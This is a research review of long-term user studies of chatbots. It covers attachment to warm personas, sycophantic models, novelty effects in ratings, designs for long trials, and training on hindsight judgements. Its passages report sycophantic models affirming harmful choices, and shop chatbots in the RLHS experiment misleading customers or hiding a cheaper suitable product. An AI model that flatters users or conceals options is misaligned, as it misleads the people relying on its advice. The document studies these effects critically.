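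At the end of the month-long trial, the researchers also tested attachment through behavior. They told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either leave at once or stay to say goodbye. 44% stayed, although it took time and earned no extra pay. The odds of staying were about twice as high as in a separate study of 1,506 people who had talked with the AI in only one session, but people were not randomly assigned between the two studies. Within the month-long trial, participants who used the warm versions were not clearly more likely to say goodbye than those who used the cold ones. Goodbyes were most common with the moderately warm version, but also fairly common with the coldest. The behavioral evidence that warmth creates attachment is therefore weaker than the survey evidence.

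Individuals differed a great deal:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues treat falling liking combined with rising wanting as a sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person will show this pattern. The estimate is one in 11 when warm conversations about personal matters are compared with cold ones about politics. The classification ignores the size of each change, so a person whose enjoyment fell slightly counts the same as one who came to dread the conversations. These figures are therefore not estimates of how many people became dependent in any clinical sense.

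After the month, users of warm and cold versions had the same average emotional health, which combined measures of depression, anxiety and well-being (estimated difference 0.00 standard deviations, confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). Social health, which covered loneliness and connection to others, differed by 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Neither result shows a benefit that would make attachment less worrying. The narrow intervals rule out large average effects over a month, good or bad, but they don't rule out serious harm to a few people.

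The warm versions put people in a slightly better mood right after a conversation, but this benefit also faded. People who spent the month discussing personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics. The personal group did no worse than people who had only the single session, while the politics group did somewhat better. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that the personal group missed a benefit rather than suffered direct harm, though again people weren't randomly assigned between the two studies.

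### Whether people tire of agreement

If people tire of warmth, they might also tire of flattery. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,364 US adults over three weeks in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Participants either had 12 conversations with one of three versions of GPT-4o or were in a group that didn't use AI. The sycophantic version affirmed the user's views, the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one looked for flaws. The versions differed only in their instructions and some editing of their replies, so the trial varied the model's behaviour but not its training.

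The researchers chose topics where agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Even so, people found the sycophantic version more helpful than the others, felt better after talking to it and were more inclined to act on its advice. They also felt more understood by it, and this feeling grew faster over the three weeks than it did with the neutral version. Other ratings stayed level or fell slightly.

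In Kirk and colleagues' trial, by contrast, people felt less understood over the weeks. The two trials differed in their models, countries and questions, and half of Kirk and colleagues' participants were debating policy, not discussing their own lives. Users may also tire more easily of a chatbot's personality than of being told they are right, because the personality stays much the same while the agreement applies to whatever they bring up that day.

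If that explanation is right, asking people later, as the timing view recommends, would help only if something had shown them in the meantime that the advice was bad. Three weeks of exposure did not make people rate agreement much lower.

In a separate test, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three versions, unlabelled, for three exchanges each and then choose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected from an even split. The people who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

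Developers collect preferences in a similar way, and a reward model fitted to these choices would learn to favor agreement. But the choices were first impressions, because each person used only one version during the three-week trial. We don't know whether they would have made the same choice after using all three for weeks.

### Effects on people's other relationships

Ibrahim and colleagues also asked participants each week how inclined they were to seek advice from the AI and from family and friends. People in the sycophantic group still favored family and friends, but by 0.37 points less, on a 7-point scale, than people in the neutral group. This difference appeared early and persisted, with little sign that it grew over the three weeks.

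The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with its social life, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people and felt about equally understood by them. The researchers preregistered satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so the result needs to be replicated. The comparison was with the neutral AI, so it can't show whether people were less satisfied than they would have been with no AI.

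The title's claim that human interaction feels more effortful comes from a different experiment, in which 592 people each had one conversation with an AI. Those who talked to the sycophantic version expected that making a friend, relative or partner understand their situation would take slightly more effort. The experiment did not track how any later conversations with those people went.

Changes in stated preferences were larger in a 28-day trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes data from 981 people in the trial who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. An earlier paper by Fang and colleagues covers other results from the same trial, so the two papers are not independent evidence. The trial randomized the topic of conversation and whether people typed, spoke to a neutral voice or spoke to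 an expressive voice. No group went without AI, and everybody used GPT-4o, so the trial did not compare models trained in different ways.

Before and after, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They could choose both an AI and a person.

| Assigned topic | Chose AI, before | Chose AI, after | Chose a person, before | Chose a person, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
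| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Not personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

People who talked to ChatGPT every day grew more inclined to confide in it only if they discussed personal matters or chose their own topics. Even after a month of personal conversations, far more people chose a human than an AI.

These results call for caution because the group with personal topics was already 11 points more likely to choose AI than the group with impersonal ones before the month began. Chance would rarely produce such a difference between random groups of roughly 330 people. The analysis includes 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, and people who disliked confiding in a chatbot may have been more likely to drop out if that was their task. Shi and colleagues adjust for the initial preferences, but this can't remove every difference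 between people who stayed and people who left.

They also found that people were more likely to choose AI at the end if ChatGPT had often validated their feelings. Raters may well reward validation, so preference training could have contributed to the change. But people who talk about their feelings a lot also give a chatbot more to validate, and they might have come to prefer AI even without the validation.

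These statements are about whom people would choose and don't record whom they talked to. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) summarizes the earlier paper on the same trial, which found that participants reported slightly less socializing by the end of the month, but also slightly less loneliness. The trial had no group that went without AI, so either change could have happened anyway. People who used ChatGPT for longer were lonelier and socialized less, but loneliness could be the reason they used it more.

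### Whether talking to an AI makes people choose it again

Shi and colleagues also ran two short experiments, with 944 people in the main analysis. Participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes, regardless of their preference. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger.

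Shi and colleagues emphasize that contact with AI leads people to choose it again, but talking to a person changed preferences more. The share who wanted an AI rose by only 2 or 3 points, from about 68%, among people who talked to one, and fell by almost 17 points, from about 62%, among those who talked to a person. Many of the people who changed their minds had found a stranger less judgmental than they feared. If this holds outside the experiment, the main risk of always having an AI available may be that people miss the conversations that would have made them want human company.

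People's preferences can also change during use, so a rating from week four measures lasting approval better than one from week one only if their tastes have stayed much the same. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who had used a warm version for a month said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future, while a single session had no such effect a month later. Training on users' later choices could reward the model for satisfying tastes it had helped to create. Later judgements are still useful because they draw on more experience than first impressions, but they aren't a neutral standard.

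### Evidence that interest fades

If companion chatbots gave people a strong desire to use them, people should keep using them after a study stops paying them to. Guingrich and Graziano tested this by assigning 183 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing the *New York Times* word games. The trial varied only whether people used a chatbot.

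Four weeks after the study ended, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. Of these, 14 had kept using Replika after the study and 6 were still using it when surveyed, compared with 40 and 26 for the word games. On average, the chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Replika users reported a stronger desire for company than the word-game group after one week and after two, but not at the end of the study.

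This is good evidence against most people becoming dependent on a companion chatbot within a few weeks, but it is less informative about a minority. If one extra person in 23 developed a problem, as Kirk and colleagues estimate for warm models, that would be about three people in a group of 65, too few for this study to detect. Word games are also a demanding comparison, because a new puzzle every day gives people a reason to come back. Both trials' results can be right, since a person can be sad to lose a chatbot and still not open the app again.

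Guingrich and Graziano also describe a study by Croes and Antheunis in which 118 people had seven short conversations with a chatbot called Mitsuku over three weeks. As the weeks passed, they liked it less and told it less about themselves. Mitsuku ran on hand-written rules and had no preference training, so people can lose interest in a chatbot even without it.

People can also come to value a tool more as the novelty fades. In a three-week study, 12 people used an AI workflow for science communication and rated it more useful after an initial phase of exploring what it could do. Most of the improvement came from learning to adapt the prompts to their own needs. A study this small, with no comparison group, can't establish much, but the result is consistent with the steady helpfulness ratings in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

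### What remains when the AI is gone

A model could also change what people are able to do without it. *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) studied this with 61 college students, who did two creative tasks a day for a week. They listed unusual uses for an everyday object in three minutes, and proposed new features for a product with no time limit. From day 2 to day 6, half the students used ChatGPT and half worked alone. Nobody used it on days 1 and 7. A follow-up on day 30 asked for unusual uses of a sponge, again without ChatGPT.

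On day 6, the ideas from the ChatGPT group had an average total novelty score of 39.8, compared with 14.8 for the students working alone. The next day, when neither group used ChatGPT, the averages were 17.6 and 13.0. Liu and colleagues conclude that the gains disappeared.

Most of them did, but the paper's figures are less clear than its conclusion. The difference in novelty on day 7 was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). Two of the 11 comparisons made after the students stopped using ChatGPT were significant, the usefulness of their product ideas on day 7 and the novelty of their ideas on day 30, and both favored the students who had used it. Two results out of 11 could be due to chance, and the day-30 averages elsewhere in the paper don't match the reported difference. With about 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest lasting benefit. It found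 no sign that using ChatGPT for five days made students less creative than the others when they worked without it.

The similarity of their ideas persisted more clearly. Before anyone used ChatGPT, the average embedding similarity between answers was 0.35 in one group and 0.36 in the other. On day 30, it was 0.39 among students who had used ChatGPT and 0.33 among those who had not. If this result holds up, what people write by themselves can become less varied, and comparing model outputs would not reveal it.

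The difference is small, though, and comes from one task about a sponge. Each student's answers appear in many of the compared pairs, so a few students with similar ideas could account for much of the difference. Because the experiment varied only whether students used ChatGPT, it can't show whether preference training was responsible. An SFT model, or a week of working from the same book of examples, might have left them with equally similar ideas.

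## How to separate lasting value from novelty

Suppose users rate a chatbot 80 out of 100 in the first week and 70 in the eighth. They may have discovered its faults, become bored, or tried a better chatbot. A rating that stays at 80 is no easier to interpret, because some users may get bored while others get better at using the chatbot, and the two effects can cancel out.

### Five reasons a rating changes

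| What changes | Example | Usual effect on the average | How a study could detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | A user enjoys a chatbot partly because it is new | Falls | Ratings recover when the company announces a "new version" but changes nothing |
| Learning to use the tool | A user finds out which instructions work | Rises | Beginners get better answers when they borrow an experienced user's prompts |
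| Habituation | A user has read ten stories about Dr. Amelia | Falls | Ratings recover when the same chatbot writes an unfamiliar kind of story |
| Dropout | Dissatisfied users leave | Rises | The average rises although the people who stayed rate the chatbot as before |
| The user's standards | A user has tried a better chatbot elsewhere | Usually falls | The user also gives lower ratings to a fixed set of comparison answers |

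A study should correct for novelty, which inflates early ratings, but not for habituation. If every story a model writes is about Dr. Amelia, the tenth really is worth less to the reader. Changed standards are harder to classify, because a person's judgment may improve after using a better model or worsen after weeks of flattery.

A short test can underestimate a tool's usefulness because users are still learning how to use it. In *Not Just Novelty* (2024), a small study of an AI workflow for science communication, participants needed an average of 4.3 of their ten sessions to get used to the tool. They rated its usefulness 5.47 out of 7 in that phase and 6.32 afterwards. A test that ended after four sessions would have missed most of the improvement.

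Dropout can raise an average even when nobody changes their mind. If 60 users rate a chatbot 80 and 40 rate it 50, the average is 68. If half of the dissatisfied users leave, the average rises to 72.5. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) simulates a more misleading case, in which a streaming service adds an advertisement between streams. The researchers added a brief rise in ad clicks and a gradual loss of users to real click data. The first week showed a gain of 0.32. The estimated long-term effect among people who stayed was 0.02, which looks harmless. But the estimated total value of all future clicks fell by 0.70, because fewer people were left to click. The researchers chose how many users would leave, so the simulation doesn't show how often studies go wrong in this way.

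### What a "new" label does by itself

*Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes* (Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock, 2026) isolated one part of novelty, the expectation that a new product is better. At the University of Washington, 48 people tried four pairs of products: computer mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots. The products in each pair worked identically and differed only in superficial features, such as color and font, and in whether they were labeled "old" or "new". The researchers balanced which version carried which label and which one people tried first, so a popular color couldn't explain the results.

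In the pair with the largest effect of the four, 77% of participants preferred the product labeled "new". The label also raised ratings of the search engine by up to 7.1%. Participants rated the chatbot they preferred up to 11.6% higher than the identical alternative. Performance changed less, though people missed the target 9.7% less often with the "new" mouse. Being comfortable with new technology did not protect people from the bias.

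Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 77/23 split corresponds to a gap of about 1.2 points between two answers, three times the gap from a 60/40 split. The effect of a label can therefore look like a substantial difference in quality. But Ma and colleagues studied only first use, so their results don't show how long the bias lasts. Their participants also hadn't spent weeks with the "old" product, as people usually have when a company releases a new model. Hiding the version name would remove the label's effect, but users could still notice that the answers had changed.

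### Following the difference between two groups

The most direct way to measure a fading effect is to keep two randomly chosen groups on different models and see whether the difference between their ratings changes. Statisticians call such a change a treatment-by-time interaction. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, describe how Microsoft tests for it. In slightly different notation, their model of the average result in week $t$ is

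$$\mu_t = a + b_t + (\tau + \delta_t)\, I$$

$I$ is 1 for the group with the new version and 0 for the other group. The term $a$ is a common starting level, and $b_t$ is whatever moves both groups in week $t$, such as a holiday. The new version's effect in the first week is $\tau$, and $\delta_t$ is how much that effect has changed since then, so $\delta_1$ is zero. Writing $T_t$ for the new version's average and $C_t$ for the old version's, the estimate is

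$$\hat{\delta}_t = (T_t - T_1) - (C_t - C_1)$$

Suppose ratings of a new model fall from 71 in week one to 66 in week eight, while ratings of the old one rise from 60 to 63. The estimate is −5 − 3 = −8, so the new model's lead shrank from 11 points to 3. Following only the new model's users would have shown a loss of 5 points.

The change reflects the users' experience only if outside events affect both groups equally. If students prefer the new model for essays and the old one for everything else, the new model's lead will shrink during the holidays even if no one has tired of it. People must also drop out at similar rates and for similar reasons in both groups, and they must not influence each other's ratings.

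One of Microsoft's experiments shows why the choice of measure matters. On the msn.com homepage, a button for the company's Mail app replaced the one for Outlook.com. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, clicks on the button next to it by 27%, and clicks on the whole page by 4.7%. The increase then shrank quickly from day to day. Sadeghi and colleagues believe that people who wanted Outlook kept clicking because the button no longer did what they expected. They stopped the experiment early to avoid annoying users further. The extra clicks probably reflected confusion rather than enthusiasm. A chatbot could get the same kind of boost when people have to rephrase a question three times. Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016), in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, similarly point out that worse search results make people search more at first, but later drive them away.

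The interaction also doesn't identify the cause of a change. In another Microsoft experiment, an application showed some users a special page about its latest update. Views of the regular page were 5.1% lower in the first three days but only 1.2% lower in the third week, and the later drop could have been chance. The special page appeared only the first time people opened the updated application, so its effect was bound to fade even if nobody's behavior changed. The researchers nevertheless present the fading effect as an example of user learning.

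### Starting people at different times

In a staggered design, people switch to the new model on different, randomly chosen dates. Suppose in week eight, people who have used the model since week one rate it 66, while people just starting rate it 74. Both groups are using the same model in the same week, so neither the season nor a recent update explains the difference. If the groups are otherwise comparable, the 8-point difference comes from their different histories of use.

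That doesn't necessarily mean they come from exposure to the new model, because the late starters have spent seven weeks with the old one, which may have taught them to write better prompts or accustomed them to worse answers. Researchers also have to track everyone they assigned to each group. Sadeghi and colleagues note that the people with the most days of use are probably the most loyal, so an effect that differs between loyal and casual users can look like a trend.

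Staggering the starting dates requires many participants because each comparison uses only two of the groups. With 12 weekly starting dates and one group that never switches, there are 13 groups. If a person's ratings in different weeks have a correlation of 0.5, the staggered estimate has 6.5 times the variance of the two-group estimate under Sadeghi and colleagues' formulas, so it needs 6.5 times as many people for the same precision.

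Simionato and colleagues found the opposite ranking when users kept joining during the experiment. The 95% confidence intervals averaged 1.08 wide with the two-group method and 0.76 with a simple staggered one, because the two-group method used only people who had been there from the start. Combining all available staggered comparisons, with more weight on the more precise ones, narrowed the intervals to 0.38. A trial in which everyone starts on the same date wouldn't have this problem, so the two-group method would suit it better.

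### Switching, withdrawing and holding back

If using a model changes people, some of the change should remain after they stop using it. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) used this idea in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* to study how people learn to ignore or notice the ads on Google's search page. They showed one group altered ads and another group the usual ones, typically for about three months, and then showed both groups identical ads. Any remaining difference had to come from what people had seen earlier.

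This withdrawal test gives no results until the end, so the researchers added a way to follow the change as it happened. Each day they drew different people from a large pool that normally saw unaltered ads and showed them the altered ads for that day only. They compared these people with the group that had seen the altered ads all along. For ten changes to the ad system, people's willingness to click approached a new level along a roughly exponential curve. The results led Google to show about 50% fewer ads on its mobile search page over two years, although short tests might have suggested that more ads would earn more money.

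In a chatbot study, researchers could put everyone on the same model for the last few weeks. If former users of a flattering model then rate the same answers lower than other people do, the flattery has probably led them to expect more praise. But unlike losing an ad, losing a chatbot can be upsetting in itself, as the goodbyes in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial suggest, and people may rate the replacement lower because it isn't the old one.

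In a crossover trial, everyone uses both models in random order. The trial compares each person's ratings of the two models, which removes stable differences between generous and strict raters. The usual analysis assumes that using the first model doesn't affect ratings of the second. That assumption is hard to defend here, since the withdrawal test is designed to measure such an effect. Each switch also reintroduces novelty, so ratings from the final weeks on each model are more informative than those from the days right after a switch.

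A long-term holdback group stays on the old version while everyone else gets the updates. Facebook keeps such a group to measure the cumulative effect of its many product changes, and *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* used it as a nine-year experiment on advertising. A holdback can reveal that a series of gains in seven-day product tests produced no cumulative gain. The method only works if the old version stays unchanged and the people in the group keep using the product. It also measures all the updates together, so if a chatbot's updates include new base models and new features, a holdback can't show what preference training contributed. The company also has to keep some people on an outdated model, which may be less safe.

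### Predicting the long run from the first weeks

When waiting is too expensive, researchers can try to predict the long-term result. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, explain how to do this by combining an experiment that has only short-term results with separate records that contain both short-term and long-term ones. To estimate whether a new chatbot will leave people with regrets, a researcher could:

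1. use records of past users to fit a formula that predicts regret after six months from their ratings, return visits and complaints in the first two weeks;
2. run a two-week experiment with the new model and the old one, and apply the formula to each participant;
3. compare the average predicted regret in the two groups.

The comparison is valid under three assumptions. Assignment to the models must be random, or as good as random after adjusting for what is known about the participants. The model must affect regret only through the early measures, a condition called surrogacy. And the early measures must predict regret in the same way for past users and participants.

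Surrogacy is the assumption most likely to fail with a flattering chatbot. Suppose that among past users, each extra point of early satisfaction was associated with 0.4 points less regret. If the new model raises satisfaction by 5 points through flattery, the researcher would predict 2 points less regret. But flattery may also encourage people to quit jobs they should have kept, so actual regret could rise. The researcher couldn't detect this error from the available data, because the experiment doesn't record regret and the older records don't show who used which model.

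Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training program whose long-term results they already had. They fit the predictions on data from three other sites, then used the program's first six quarters to estimate its effect on employment over nine years. The estimate was close to the actual effect, with standard errors 35% smaller. They recommend building a library of short-term measures that have correctly predicted long-term results in several studies.

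To predict users' long-term reactions to a chatbot from early measures, someone would first have to run long trials. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports a model that uses early measures, such as the relevance of ads, to predict how users' reactions to ads will change, but each data point behind the model was a long study. The choice of what to predict also matters. *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (Xu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) looks for early signs that users will return to a platform. Return visits are easy to record, but people may return to a chatbot because they want it more, even while they like it less.

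### How much a short test can overestimate

Take an invented example in which people use a new model once a day, and its lead over the old one in session $t$ is

$$3 + 8e^{-(t-1)/5}$$

The lasting lead is 3 points, and novelty initially adds another 8. The total lead falls from 11 points in the first session to 5.4 in the seventh and 3.2 in the twentieth. It averages about 7.8 over the first seven sessions, so a one-week test would overestimate the lasting lead by a factor of more than two and a half. The average over sessions 14 to 20 is 3.4, close to the lasting lead, while the average over all 20 sessions is still about 5.2. Waiting until the novelty has worn off therefore works better here than averaging over a longer period that includes the first week.

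In practice, nobody knows the formula. The warm models' lead in engagingness fell from 11 points to 4 over 20 sessions, and this fits a lead that eventually disappears:

$$11e^{-(t-1)/18.8}$$

It also fits a lead that levels off at 3 points:

$$3 + 8e^{-(t-1)/9.1}$$

| Session | Lead that fades to zero | Lead that levels off at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| 10 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
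| 40 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| 60 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

The two curves stay less than a point apart during the first 20 sessions. The 95% confidence interval for the warm models' average lead over the month was about 2 points either way, so the curves would have been hard to tell apart within that month. The figures 11 and 4 also come from straight lines that Kirk and colleagues fitted to the ratings. A straight line can show that the lead shrank, but not whether it was leveling off. Any lasting lead from zero to just under 4 points would fit both figures, given a suitable rate of decay.

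Sadeghi et al. and Simionato et al. estimate long-term effects by fitting an exponential curve and extending it. This is reasonable once the curve has almost leveled off, but before then the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape. With one session every weekday, session 60 falls at the end of week 12. By then the two curves are 2.5 points apart, a difference that a large trial could detect.

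People may keep liking advice that harms them, so even a permanent lead in user ratings doesn't prove lasting value. A trial also has to measure how the advice affected the people who received it.

### The trial that is missing

None of the trials that followed users for weeks compared a model before and after preference training. Such a trial would start with an SFT model and a copy further trained on human preferences. Developers of open models such as Olmo 3 already publish checkpoints from both stages, but some of Olmo's preference pairs come from AI judges, so training a copy for the trial would be better. Both models would need the same safety filters, because models often learn to refuse dangerous requests from preference data.

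Researchers would randomly assign each participant to one of two copies for 12 weeks. Both copies would have the same name and interface, and nobody would describe either as new or improved. At the start of week 13, the researchers would swap the models for a random half of each group without announcing it, and the trial would continue until week 16.

The swap would allow two further comparisons. In the last weeks, some users of the preference-trained copy would have had it for months and others for only a few weeks, so a difference between their ratings would show the combined effect of novelty, learning and habituation. If SFT users who had spent 12 weeks with the other copy rated the SFT copy differently than the rest did, their earlier experience would have changed their habits or standards. The researchers should analyze the first week after the swap separately, since any sudden change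 can annoy people.

Every few weeks, all participants would also rate answers from a third model so that the researchers can track changes in their standards. These answers should be new to the participants but similar in quality each time. The researchers should keep surveying people who stop using the chatbot, and should pay participants for completing surveys, not for continuing to use it.

The trial would be large but feasible. Kirk and colleagues estimated the average lead to within 2 points with roughly 1,600 people in the warm and cold groups combined. With the same precision, a trial of two models would have about an 80% chance of detecting a lasting lead of 3 points. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 11% of participants did not complete four weeks. If people kept leaving at that rate, researchers would have to recruit about 2,300 people to have 1,600 left after 12 weeks. They would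 need more to analyze the swapped groups precisely.

Ratings alone wouldn't be enough, so the trial would need four other outcomes:

- Repetition seen by each user. People ask for different things, so everyone would also complete a few common tasks each week, such as requesting a story. The researchers would compare each answer with that person's earlier ones and count the different ideas the person had seen. Comparing answers across users as well would reveal a loss that no individual could notice.
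- Expert-rated originality. Professional writers who didn't know which model wrote the answers would rate them for originality and quality separately. They would read several weeks of one user's answers together, because a single story about Dr. Amelia can seem original.
- Accuracy of users' beliefs. Participants would discuss factual questions with the model, some of which invite a common mistake, and answer them a week later without its help. This measures what people came away believing, which can differ from whether the model's answer was technically correct.
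- Delayed regret. Some weeks after asking for advice, people would see a summary of what they asked and what the model told them, then report what they did and whether they regret it.

In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) propose a similar summary for recommender systems. Users would review a month of recommendations and their own use, then rate how happy they are with them. The researchers argue that informed judgements made in hindsight are better than immediate ones, and note that many people watch more television than they later approve of.

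Regret is an imperfect measure because people can't see how the alternative would have turned out. Randomly assigning people to different models partly solves this, since the difference in average regret between the groups estimates the effect of the advice. But people may never regret a bad decision if a chatbot has persuaded them that it was brave. Where possible, researchers should also record outcomes that don't depend on the person's opinion, such as whether a purchase was returned.

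### What each view predicts

The table gives the predictions for the preference-trained copy compared with the SFT copy.

| Outcome | Optimization view | Inheritance view | Timing view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval in week 1 | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Approval in week 12 | No firm prediction | Still higher | Lead much smaller or gone |
| Repetition seen by each user | Clearly more | About the same | No prediction about the amount, but ratings fall most where repetition is greatest |
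| Expert-rated originality | Lower | About the same, or higher because fewer answers fail | Lower if familiar answers make a better first impression |
| Accuracy of users' beliefs | Worse where raters favored agreement | As good or better | Worse where people can't check an answer at once |
| Delayed regret | Higher where raters favored agreement | No higher | Higher, despite good first ratings |

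Higher approval in the first week would confirm that the training had worked. If raters barely preferred the trained copy, finding no harm later would be weak evidence that preference training is harmless. Higher early approval wouldn't help to choose between the three views, though, since it follows from all of them.

The optimization view would be hard to defend if approval rose clearly but users of both copies saw the same number of different ideas and the experts found those ideas equally original. Its claim about truth needs a separate test. Before the trial, the researchers could identify the factual questions on which raters had preferred agreement to correction. If the view is right, users' beliefs should become less accurate on those questions and may improve on the others. If beliefs on those questions were no less accurate, that would count against the view, whatever happened to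 variety.

The inheritance view would be hurt most if the preference-trained copy were much more repetitive than the other copy. In the open-ended tasks where researchers have compared training stages, preference training removed between 5% and a third of the variety left after SFT. A loss well above a third would be hard to describe as a minor addition to earlier convergence, while a loss under 5% would support the view. A result in between would leave both sides partly right. If users of the preference-trained copy had more regret or less accurate beliefs, that would count against the view's claim that the side effects are manageable, unless the developers could have detected and corrected these problems.

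The timing view predicts that first impressions mislead. The view would lose most of its support if the preference-trained copy kept its full lead for 12 weeks and its users had no more regrets than the other users. But a lasting lead wouldn't refute it if the preference-trained copy's users later regretted more of the advice they had taken.

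## Whether models can be trained on later judgements

If people regret advice they liked at first, developers could train on their later judgement instead. Researchers have tried this with simulated outcomes, and another team has collected later judgements from a few real users without training on them. Companies mostly rely on whether users come back, which is easier to collect data on.

### Rating advice after a simulated outcome

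Liang and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). In their main experiment, a customer asks a shop's chatbot about three products. The chatbot can see a list of their features, but the customer can't. Training has four steps:

1. An AI model playing the customer asks which products have a feature it needs, then buys one or leaves.
2. The same AI model works out what follows, which here means whether the product has the feature, and the customer finds out.
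3. The customer says which of two shops gave better service.
4. The chatbot trains on 10,000 such choices, using either DPO or reinforcement learning against a reward model.

The RLHF version skips the second step, so the customer chooses between the shops right after the conversations.

Liang and colleagues also calculated each customer's true utility. A purchase without the required feature scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. With reinforcement learning on a Llama 2 chatbot, average utility was −0.71 after training on immediate choices and 0.18 after training with hindsight. When the small chatbot model predicted the outcomes itself, average utility was still 0.12. The simulation therefore doesn't need to be very accurate, although outcomes in this task are easy to predict because the product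 list usually contains the answer.

The researchers then tested two Llama 3 chatbots on 200 people, 100 for each chatbot. Each person did one of ten shopping tasks with an assigned requirement. They could ask about the required feature, ask about the price or make a decision, and the chatbot's replies were written in advance. They rated the service from 1 to 5, and then those who had bought something learned whether it met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product. The researchers counted returns as regret.

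| | Trained on immediate choices | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

A company that surveyed customers at the end of the chat would have found the two chatbots equally good.

This is solid evidence that people rate a chatbot lower once they learn it misled them, and that training can take those lower ratings into account. But the study took about five minutes, participants didn't spend their own money, and the outcome was far easier to check than the outcome of most personal advice.

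Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight ratings approach the ideal ones as the evaluator sees further ahead. Their bound implies that if people value each day at a fraction $\gamma$ of the day before, a rating that covers the first $N$ days after the advice can miss up to $\gamma^{N+1}$ of the total at stake. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a rating can miss up to 73% if it covers 30 days and up to 2.5% if it covers a year.

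The method also has a limitation even in the shop. Customers in this version learn only about what they bought, so the chatbot can't get a lower rating for hiding a better option. One customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Products A and B both had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight said that only A was suitable. The customer bought A, found that the racks were adjustable, and had no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues also tried revealing everything about every product, but real customers seldom learn that much.

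### Asking real users a second time

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting later judgements from people's everyday use of chatbots. The paper's browser extension, BITE, detects conversations on nine topics where advice often leads to action, such as shopping, travel and homework, and prompts the user to rate the answer immediately on qualities such as accuracy and trustworthiness. If a related email later appears in Gmail, such as a hotel booking, BITE shows the old conversation and prompts the user to reconsider the rating.

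It also keeps the user's browsing history between the two ratings on their computer and asks permission before sharing it. The history can show that someone checked other sources before changing their mind.

Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, 71 of which received both an initial and a later rating, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings changed in 40 conversations and fell in 32 of those. Accuracy ratings changed in 23 and fell in 20 of those. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that the policy had been repealed. Another raised a rating after reading several research papers.

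The direction of the changes fits the timing view, but the evidence is weak. Only the fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and it would not be significant after correcting for the five qualities tested. All 71 pairs came from the same eight people, and 69% of the recorded conversations were about homework. If most first ratings were near the top of the scale, ratings had more room to fall than to rise.

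A matching email in Gmail is a crude sign that something has happened. BITE requires the email and the conversation to share more than half of their combined vocabulary. An email with 100 different words can never match a conversation with 200 or more, so the method will tend to miss long conversations. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that a matching email doesn't prove that the user acted on the advice. They also can't tell whether people's later ratings were more accurate or only reflected hindsight bias.

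The study tested whether researchers can collect such ratings but did not train a model on them. RLHS did train models, but its feedback came from AI customers. Training on real people's judgements of real outcomes remains a proposal in both lines of work.

### Return visits as a target

A company's servers already record return visits for every user, including the many who never rate an answer or fill in a survey. These visits are also some evidence of value, because people tend to abandon a product that keeps failing them.

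But a good answer can also make a return visit unnecessary. Suppose 100 people ask about a clause in their lease. One model settles the matter for 80 of them, and the other 20 come back the next day. A vaguer model settles it for only 50, so it gets more return visits the next day despite being less helpful. Monthly return visits are a better guide, since people who got a good answer may return with a new problem, but they can still reflect habit, a lack of alternatives, or wanting to use the model without liking it.

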